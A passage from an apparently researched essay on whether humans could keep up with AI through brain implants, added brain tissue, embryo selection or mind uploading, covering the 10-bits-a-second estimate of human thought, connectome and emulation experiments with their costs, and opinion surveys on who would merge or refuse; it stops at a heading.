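Their simplest example is an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. A random character would carry several bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. The typist's output is therefore

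2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Finger movement apparently isn't what limits the rate at which people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, without having to turn the faces. One champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5 bits a second.

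Some activities come out well above ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech, although they estimate only 13 for listening to English. The difference depends largely on how much of a sentence the listener could have predicted. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to account for the preceding words and found that conversational English averages about 13 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested but still puts the step-by-step part of human thought at tens of bits a second. Even if the 10-bit figure is too low by a factor of five, it is still tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit.

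The man with ALS communicates at about 4.7 bits a second when he uses the system at home, calculated the same way as for the typist. An interface that let him speak at the normal rate would almost triple this, to about 13. If Zheng and Meister are right, adding more electrodes after that would make little difference. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of his implant, since they predict that he would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

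Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that behaviour is slow but argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that reading a simple intention from the brain might still take a great deal of data. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car even though the number plate contains only a few characters. He also argues that people want rich experience as well as efficient communication, and that nobody who can see would swap their sight for a spoken description of the room, even if it contained everything they would have noticed. These are good reasons to build better implants for blind and paralysed people, but they do not show that a hybrid could keep up with pure AI.

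The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, which would raise it enormously. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, the kind that matter when someone decides what a powerful machine should do.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, concedes to the advocates that existing measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, because they all come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be nearly as fast as the hardware, because the brain evolved to control a body and mammals' brain rhythms have barely changed even as their brains grew thousands of times larger. The brain also contains words someone is considering, reading silently or deliberately holding back. An implant that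 sent every half-formed reply would be fast, but few people would want one, and the more of these words an interface can read, the more the user has to check before anything counts as what they meant to say.

A better reply is that the speed of typing would be irrelevant if an artificial part could exchange information with the brain as the brain's two halves do with each other. Ten bits a second is the output of a whole person, not the traffic between parts of a brain. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the cortex. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits, so one spike a second in each fibre would carry 400 million bits a second. This reading of merging fits Musk's comparison of the AI to an extra layer of cortex better than it fits his remarks about thumbs.

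Nobody knows how to build such a connection, though. It would have to write detailed information into the brain as well as read it, and writing has been much less successful. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has since helped many people with macular degeneration read letters again, but their restored vision is still coarse. Skills would be even harder to write into a brain. Jiang argues that a copy of one pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another person, whose hands, muscles and practised habits differ. An artificial brain region might need years of training with its owner, as natural ones do.

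Some advocates would use interfaces to shape AI. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for the technology, Pugnet (2026) argues that brain recordings could teach AI directly what people want, so that it wouldn't have to infer this from what they write. The 10-bit limit might not apply here, since the AI could learn from brain activity that people never express. But brain activity is not the same as a considered wish. A dieter's brain could respond very strongly to cake, and an AI that treated this response as an instruction would serve the dieter badly. This approach might also produce a better-behaved AI without merging anyone with it.

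### Added brain tissue

If the biological brain is the bottleneck, another possibility is to enlarge it with brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares organoids with electronic interfaces in a theoretical model. An interface can add any amount of computing power, but Kitamura assumes that a person must use their own brain to genuinely consent to what the system does. The brain's processing speed limits how fast it can exchange information with the machine, so the person eventually can no longer keep up with the decisions made in their name.

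Added brain tissue would raise this limit, because the model counts it as part of the person's brain. Kitamura also assumes that adding more tissue creates a greater risk of changing who the person is, and so favours combining tissue with electronics. These conclusions rest on the assumptions rather than on any experiment. The assumptions conflict to some extent, because if the new tissue might turn the patient into somebody else, it is hard to be confident that its consent is the patient's.

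Researchers at Stanford reported in 2022 that human brain organoids transplanted into newborn rats grew, responded when the rats' whiskers moved, and could influence the rats' behaviour. This is far from making a healthy adult more intelligent. Organoid neurons are no faster than ordinary human neurons, so even a much larger brain would think slowly compared with a computer.

### Choosing among embryos

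Genetic selection can't help anyone already alive, but parents could use it to have more intelligent children. A couple undergoing IVF has several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give a polygenic score, which is a prediction of a trait such as intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is

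15 × E(max of *n*) × √(*r*²/2) IQ points.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. E(max of *n*) is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average, about 1.54 for ten embryos. *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people. With ten embryos and an *r*² of 0.10, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

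| Embryos | *r*² = 0.10 | *r*² = 0.20 | *r*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Better predictors help more than extra embryos, because the best of a hundred isn't ten times as far above average as the best of ten. A couple would also be lucky to get ten viable embryos from one round of IVF, and the best one may not lead to a birth.

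Published polygenic scores typically have an *r*² of about 0.10 for performance on intelligence tests. A score from a 2022 study of about three million people predicted 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in years of schooling. Companies now claim to predict intelligence itself better. Herasight, which sells embryo screening in the United States, reported in 2025 that its score correlated with intelligence at slightly over 0.4. That is an *r*² of about 0.17, which gives an expected gain of nearly 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

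Critics doubt that parents would gain so much. Part of a score's accuracy can come from the homes that well-educated parents provide, which don't differ between embryos of the same couple. When researchers compare siblings, the effects of genetic variants shrink by roughly half for schooling and by less for test performance. Halving a predictor's effects would reduce a gain of 5 points to about 2.5. Most of the data also come from people of European ancestry, and the scores work less well for people of other ancestries.

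In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points, using the scores then available. In large families with grown children, they also found that the child with the best genetic score for height was often not the tallest. The same would be true of intelligence. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, an average gain of 5 points gives the chosen child only about a 64 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen sibling. The European Society of Human Genetics has called this kind of embryo screening unproven and unethical, partly because parents may not understand how uncertain the predictions are.

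Gene editing could give parents combinations of genes beyond those in the embryos they happened to produce. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, after trying to make twin girls resistant to HIV, and went to prison for it. Intelligence is a much harder target because it depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 20 points would take a hundred edits in one embryo. Researchers would first have to distinguish the variants that affect intelligence from those merely inherited alongside them, and each edit would risk damage elsewhere in the genome.

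Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman considered a more powerful method in 2014. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process in the laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up. Bostrom and Shulman estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 130 IQ points, though with diminishing returns. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but nobody has reported a human baby born this way. A gain of 130 points is also far beyond what IQ tests can measure, because the scale ranks people against one another and nobody has ever been that far above average.

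Even such a child would think with ordinary neurons. It might make important discoveries that no one alive could make, but it would not approach the trillions of trillions of times human ability that de Garis has in mind. It would also take as long as other children to grow up. A child born from an embryo transferred in December 2026 would turn twenty in 2047. At the slower of de Garis's rates, computer chips would be about a thousand times more powerful by then. For this reason, some supporters of genetic enhancement also want to pause AI development while the children grow up.

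## Experiments towards copying a brain into a computer

An upload would not be limited by the speed of neurons, which is its main attraction over implants and embryo selection. Researchers have mapped every neuron in a worm and in a fruit fly, and simulations built from the maps reproduce some of the animals' responses. But nobody has faithfully emulated any animal, and the largest comparable map of human brain tissue covers less than a millionth of a brain.

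### From tissue to software

The plan to scan and copy a brain goes back to a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the workshop's discussions into a roadmap with eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions treated as single units down to quantum effects in molecules. A coarse emulation needs less computing power than a detailed one, but its builders must understand more about what each region does. Most participants thought the right level lay between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracked the chemistry inside each cell. The roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the first level and 10²⁵ at the second, a ten-million-fold difference that nobody has yet resolved.

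IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), a notice from an institute that Bostrom co-founded, suggested that extrapolating current technology could achieve whole brain emulation. In an interview, MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene objected that the roadmap, a workshop report, dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure. It offered little on how to work out what an unfamiliar system does, which has turned out to be the harder problem.

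Imaging a brain can take years, but brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply, so researchers first have to preserve it. They pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels, which bonds proteins together and holds the cells in place. In 2015 researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine added an antifreeze, so that a fixed brain could be stored at −135°C without ice damage. Their method won prizes for preserving a rabbit's brain and later a pig's, after judges examined the connections under an electron microscope, though intact connections don't prove that everything a mind depends on has survived. One of the researchers, Robert McIntyre, co-founded Nectome, the company Altman signed up with. The fixative is fatal, so anyone hoping to upload this way would have to start the procedure at death or very soon after.

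Technicians then cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each one with an electron microscope. They need such fine resolution because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. In a newer technique, expansion microscopy, they embed the tissue in a gel that swells, expanding the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. This technique can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

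Software then follows each neuron from one image to the next. It can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two together. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick, so even one error per 10,000 sections would mean about five errors along it. People therefore check and correct the software's work, which is called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

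To make the diagram do anything, modellers give each neuron an equation. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly any extra voltage leaks away. Each sᵢ(t) is the signal from another neuron, and wᵢ is the strength of that connection, which is negative for inhibitory connections. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets.

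Finally, researchers run the model and compare it with the living animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. No brain does exactly the same thing twice, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's variation from one trial to the next.

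### The worm's missing numbers

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons in coloured pen on printed photographs. Forty years later, no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

Part of the reason is that a connectome shows which connections exist, but not the values of wᵢ, τ or the firing threshold in the equation above. Images offer some clues, since larger synapses tend to be stronger and software can often infer which chemical a synapse releases. But a connectome is a snapshot, so it contains no rule for how the strengths change as the animal learns, and a model without such a rule could not form new memories.

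Neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Many release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant cells and affect them for seconds or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as one would expect from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. If wiring alone is not enough to predict signals in a worm with 300 neurons, we shouldn't assume that it is enough to copy a human brain.

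BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, represents 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. But its builders set the connection strengths by adjusting them until the model's activity resembled recordings, not by measuring them, and quite different strengths can produce similar activity.

Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without trying to model the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The team's results suggest that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

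### A fly in a virtual sandpit

The FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024. The connectome has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male's central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The new map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry for moving its legs and wings.

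In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every synapse the same basic strength and tuned that one number so that a strong taste of sugar would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model's other parameters came from the map, from earlier measurements of fly neurons and from software that inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, such as which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs for feeding.

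This is the best evidence so far that wiring carries a lot of information about behaviour. But the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, which depend on well-studied and fairly direct pathways. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, and they never learn.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating banana while a brain flickered beside it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon's goal is close to the merger position. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes it as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence."

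Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) claims much less than the publicity did. The demonstration joins Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that other researchers had built. When the fly touches food, the program activates its sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in its antennae. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. It converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", using rules that Eon's staff chose by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon concedes that the fly's vision is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on its behavior, and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

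The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body contributes so much to the behaviour that a random signal could produce something that looked like a fly. The foundation, which Koene helped to start, adds that the sandpit may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. It also points out that the activity shown came from a separate model of the visual system, which other researchers had trained on a task and which doesn't represent any particular fly.

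These criticisms are largely right, and Eon's own account supports most of them. The demonstration still showed that a brain model based on a connectome can exchange signals with a simulated body and trigger several behaviours in a sensible order. Eon could find out how much the connectome contributed by shuffling the connections and running the fly again. If it still cleaned itself and found the banana, the wiring would explain little of its behaviour. Until then, Shiu's 164 comparisons are better evidence about the brain model than the video is.

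### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as a fly's. Before killing the mouse, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, so they can compare a neuron's connections with its activity. Learning to infer activity from structure would require this kind of evidence. Much of the map is still rough, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons.

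Researchers on a related project trained a neural network without any wiring data, using 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could predict how the neurons would respond to new films, and the researchers could adapt it to another mouse by retraining only part of it. In the roadmap's terms this is a simulation, since the network's internal workings needn't resemble the mouse's. Accurate predictions of brain activity therefore aren't enough to show that a model works the way the brain does.

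Human tissue is harder to obtain. The largest sample mapped in this detail is another cubic millimetre, which surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and only 104 of them had been fully proofread when the map came out in 2024.

Researchers in China have simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, the same number as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections between regions from brain scans that can't show individual neurons, so the network doesn't copy the wiring of any actual person's brain.

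### What a human brain would cost

The cost of imaging depends mostly on the volume of tissue. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes 10 nanometres across, and storing two bytes for each takes 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a top electron microscope that splits its beam into 91 parts can image about 200 million of these cubes a second, allowing for interruptions. Running it costs at least $1,000 an hour. They also estimate that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron from start to finish. The table applies these rates to three brains.

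| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) |
| Time on one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Imaging alone | $56,000 | $700 million | $1.7 trillion |
| Whole map at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

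At these prices, a large scientific project could afford to map a mouse brain but not a human one. Finishing the human imaging in ten years would also take about 19,000 microscopes. The human figures are extrapolated from much smaller brains, and the real cost per neuron could differ a lot. It could be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young zebrafish's, or lower because a factory-sized operation might be far more efficient than a laboratory. Storage is less of an obstacle because software can already compress images of this kind up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the human data to about 19 exabytes.

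Running the emulation might be cheaper than making it. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron in a fairly simple model. At the same rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, each with 288 gigabytes. Large AI companies already have more chips than that. But getting the chips to exchange signals quickly enough is difficult, and a model that included each cell's chemistry would need far more of them. An upload that ran slower than a living brain would lose its main advantage in competing with pure AI.

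### How much AI is helping

AI has already greatly reduced the human work needed to trace neurons. In 2018 people took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one fly neuron by hand, and FlyWire's software reduced the human work to about 19 minutes. Mammals are harder, and correcting the nearby branches of a single neuron in the mouse cortex has taken around 40 hours. In 2025 a team including Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that increased the rate of proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse tissue. Corrected neurons also provide training data for the next system.

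Even if AI eventually made tracing free, imaging a human brain would cost about $1.7 trillion at today's rates, so microscopes would become the main expense. AI might help engineers design faster ones, but someone would still have to build them and prepare more than a kilogram of tissue without losing sections.

AI also helps with modelling, because researchers can now adjust the unknown numbers in a brain model by the method used to train neural networks, working backwards from errors in the output. This requires recordings of neurons, which are scarce. Nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In people, the best type of probe picks up about a hundred neurons during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers building a human emulation would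 have to infer most of its activity from structure, using rules worked out in animals.

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the same report's estimate, so more money and staff could speed up the research considerably. Some of the findings might also help companies build pure AI sooner.

### Telling one brain from another

Someone hoping to upload wants to preserve whatever makes them different from other people, so even a perfect model of a typical fly would be no use to them. None of the results so far tests whether a model captures individual differences. Shiu compared his model with experiments on other flies because the mapped fly was dead, so the model's success reflects what flies have in common.

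As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Some of these differences may have no effect, and an emulation wouldn't need to copy those exactly, but researchers would have to find out which ones matter.

Researchers could use fruit flies to test whether an emulation reproduces an individual brain. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a consistent preference for turning left or right. Researchers could measure this preference in twenty flies, scan their brains, and have a second team build the emulations without knowing which way each fly prefers to turn. Guessing would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. A model of a typical fly would turn the same way every time, so it would get about half of them right if the flies were evenly divided. At $100 a neuron, mapping the twenty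 brains would cost about $280 million, but the price is falling.

A harder version would test memory. Researchers could train half the flies to avoid one smell and half to avoid another, then see whether each emulation avoided the same smell as its fly. Success would show that the scan had captured something the animal learned, which is much closer to what an upload needs.

Conversation alone would be a poor test of a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation should either remember the event or say that it doesn't. Before the scan, the person could record answers to hundreds of questions about things they had never written down or told anyone, and seal them for later comparison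 with the emulation's answers.

People misremember too, so the emulation shouldn't have to get everything right. The person could answer the same questions twice, a month apart. If their two sets of answers matched 90 per cent of the time, an emulation that matched their answers about as often would have done as well as could be expected, especially if it made some of the same mistakes. It should also learn new skills at the person's usual speed, since a copy with the right memories could still have the wrong rules for learning. Passing these tests would show that the copy was accurate, but not that it was the same person.

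### Replacing a living brain piece by piece

These experiments contribute much less to gradual replacement, the route that Chalmers trusts more. Researchers can take years to scan dead tissue and go back to correct mistakes, whereas a surgeon replacing neurons would have to make every part work at once in a living brain. Each artificial neuron would have to fit into a space a few hundredths of a millimetre across, connect to thousands of synapses, handle chemical as well as electrical signals, and run for decades without overheating its neighbours. It would also have to behave like the particular neuron it replaced, so someone would have to find the numbers that are missing for the worm for each human cell, while the patient was still using it.

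The pace would also be demanding. Replacing 1 per cent of a human brain every month, as in Chalmers's example, means replacing about 330 neurons a second for more than eight years. Surgeons could replace larger pieces at once, but the process would lose some of the gradualness that made this route attractive.

Existing implants are a long way from copying a brain into a computer. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the ear, and the memory device tested in epilepsy patients stimulated the hippocampus without taking over its function. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is funding attempts to repair damaged cortex with grafts of new tissue. If these succeed, they could show that a brain can incorporate replacement parts and keep working. But the grafts, like organoids, would be no faster than ordinary brain tissue.

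## Surveys of who would merge and who would refuse

Even if surgeons could replace a living brain piece by piece, many people might not want them to. This is the basis of the political objection in de Garis's 2001 draft. Peace between Cosmists and Terrans would require all of humanity to merge "at the same rate", and he thought it obvious that this would not happen.

Some people will refuse to merge, and others will start late or upgrade slowly. Those who fall behind will have as much to fear from the people ahead of them as from a machine, and they will want to attack before the gap grows too wide.

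Taken literally, De Garis's condition would fail even if everybody were eager to merge. If artificial components double in power every two years, a person who starts ten years after their neighbour and upgrades at the same pace will always have components 1/32 as powerful. But people with unequal power can live together peacefully, as billionaires and cleaners do in the same cities. De Garis must therefore also claim that many people will refuse to merge, and that they would rather fight than live alongside those who did.

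De Garis thinks a merger that only some people joined would make fighting between Terrans and Cosmists more likely, since Terrans couldn't easily tell hybrids from ordinary people. In his 2008 paper, he predicted that Terrans would attack sooner as Cyborgs became more common in daily life. They would seize a world government and try to kill Cosmists and Cyborgs in a global purge. He also thought some Cosmists might change sides once they saw how Cyborgs behaved.

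De Garis offers little evidence that many people would refuse to merge with machines, and opinion surveys are a better test. When an audience member in Melbourne suggested that artilects might gradually join human society until "they become us and we become them", De Garis replied that it was naive to think everyone would want this, since most mothers would be repelled by the idea of modifying their babies.

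### Brain chips and the public

In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78 per cent of American adults said they would not want a computer chip in their brain to help them process information. Pew had asked a similar question in 2016. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reported an international YouGov poll.

| Poll | Who answered | Implant | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
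| Pew, 2016 | More than 4,000 US adults | Chip for a much improved ability to concentrate and process information | 32% would want it | 66% |
| Pew, 2022 | 10,260 US adults | Chip to process information far more quickly and accurately | 20% would want it | 78% |
| YouGov, 2024 | People in 17 countries or territories | Chip implanted in the brain | 20% would consider it | Not reported |

Pew changed its wording between the two surveys, so the fall from 32 to 20 per cent may not be a real change in opinion. But the polls show no sign of growing support, even though YouGov's came out about six months after Neuralink first operated on a patient.

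Some news coverage made the public sound much keener. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, wrote that six in ten Americans would consider a chip if they could turn it on and off. But the 59 per cent in Pew's survey said only that an off switch would make widespread use of the chips more acceptable, which someone could believe without wanting a chip themselves.

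Most people in the 2022 survey favoured brain implants for medical uses, with 77 per cent supporting implants that would help paralysed people move and 64 per cent supporting their use to treat mental decline in old age. Only 25 per cent favoured an implant that would let people search the internet by thought, which is close to what Musk has in mind, and 42 per cent opposed it. When Pew Research Center asked about chips for faster thinking, 63 per cent said they were "meddling with nature" and crossed a line.

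Refusal was common in every group. More women than men (61 per cent against 50) thought widespread use would be bad for society. The religious divide was wider, with 81 per cent of highly religious people, but only half of the least religious, calling the chips meddling with nature. Disagreement between men and women would occur within most families, which might restrain both sides. Religious disagreement could make conflict more likely, because people often marry and make friends within their own faith. After Pew adjusted for religion, education and sex, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want a chip, so there is little sign that refusal would fade as older people died.

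### Moral reactions to uploading

A person can refuse to upload without minding if others do, so people's views of those who upload help show how hostile Terrans might be. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues tested these views in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, which reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story adapted from Moravec, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

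People condemned the scientist more if they placed a high moral value on purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans were more approving, as were people who feared death in the one study that measured that fear. The paper also reports that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. But it describes a high score on the suicide scale as *approving* of suicide, so the reverse may be true.

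One of the studies varied whether the scientist in the story uploaded himself into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and found no detectable difference in how readers responded. This fits de Garis's view that a human appearance wouldn't reassure Terrans. But only about 40 people read each version, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Laakasuo and colleagues studied what predicts condemnation and did not measure the share of people who would upload. They also asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, and the average answers were between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. These reactions are much milder than the murderous hatred de Garis expects, but a scientist in a story is also much less threatening than a real colleague who has become a million times more capable.

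Laakasuo et al. (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellian people, who are more willing than most to manipulate others for their own ends, were more likely to approve of mind uploading. If they were also more likely to upload themselves, other people would have good reason to be wary of the first uploads.

### What experts expect

More academic philosophers think that uploading would kill them than think they would survive it. Of the 7,685 invited to take an online survey in late 2020, 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 answered a question on "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)". Some 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 28 per cent chose "survival", and the rest gave other answers.

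Their theories of personal identity don't fully explain this. In the same survey, 44 per cent favoured a psychological view, which seems to let a person survive as an upload, and only 19 per cent favoured a biological one. They were also less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40 per cent calling it death and 35 per cent calling it survival. Some may accept that a copy could continue a person's life but doubt that a computer could be conscious. Even guaranteed survival wouldn't persuade everyone, since 41 per cent said they would not choose immortality.

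Likely early adopters feel very differently. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, which recruited people interested in freezing the dead for possible revival, 43 per cent said they cared as much about their future self 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. Respondents took part because of that interest, so their answers don't represent the general public. But they suggest that a committed minority might go first while most people held back.

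Other people might refuse because they expect the procedure to fail. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strength. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions with fixative and antifreeze could in theory yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive.

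The neuroscientists disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. Their estimates of the chance of recovering at least some memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median forecast for a human emulation was a 10 per cent chance by 2075, 50 per cent by about 2125 and 90 per cent by 2200.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received replies from only about 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists they contacted, and one of the authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation. The invitation described the survey only as being about memory, which should have reduced the number of people who took part out of enthusiasm for uploading. The respondents made their forecasts in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and that progress could bring the dates forward. If the dates are roughly right, though,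 many of the people who will face the choice haven't been born yet, and a poll of adults in 2022 is a poor guide to what they will want.

### How far opinions could change

All these surveys asked about products that don't exist. Only 5 per cent of Pew's respondents in 2022 had heard a lot about brain chips for enhancement, and 32 per cent had heard a little. Someone who dislikes the idea in a questionnaire might feel differently after a friend had the operation and seemed happier and no less human. Six in ten of Pew's respondents also thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread.

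Ethicists and scientists who hope to change people's minds sometimes blame reluctance on unfamiliarity. After a follow-up survey of 334 American doctors in October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston told epocrates, a medical information service, that doctors who had thought about preserving dying patients were more receptive to the idea. But people often read about an idea because they already like it. In Pew's survey, those who had heard of brain chips were slightly more likely to call them good for society (19 per cent, against 13 per cent of everyone) and just as likely to call them bad.

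Earlier technologies give mixed evidence on whether opposition to merging would fade. Many people condemned IVF before the first birth in 1978, but it is now routine in much of the world. Many Europeans still avoid genetically modified food after three decades. Opinion could also turn against merging if an early implant went badly wrong.

De Garis's first claim would hold even if many more people came to favour merging. If nine in ten eventually accepted it, about 800 million would still refuse.

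### De Garis's audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis held votes on whether to build artilects despite the risk. The results were usually between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against, and he took this division as a sign that the eventual war would be especially bitter.

This was an informal count of people who had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects and had just heard de Garis give it. He doesn't report how many voted. The question also offered no merger option, so someone who wanted to become an artilect but not be exterminated by one had to vote yes or no, or abstain. De Garis noticed that most people, like him, were torn between awe at what artilects could become and horror at the prospect of war. The even split on a yes-or-no question therefore makes the audience look more polarized than it was.

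### Refusal without war

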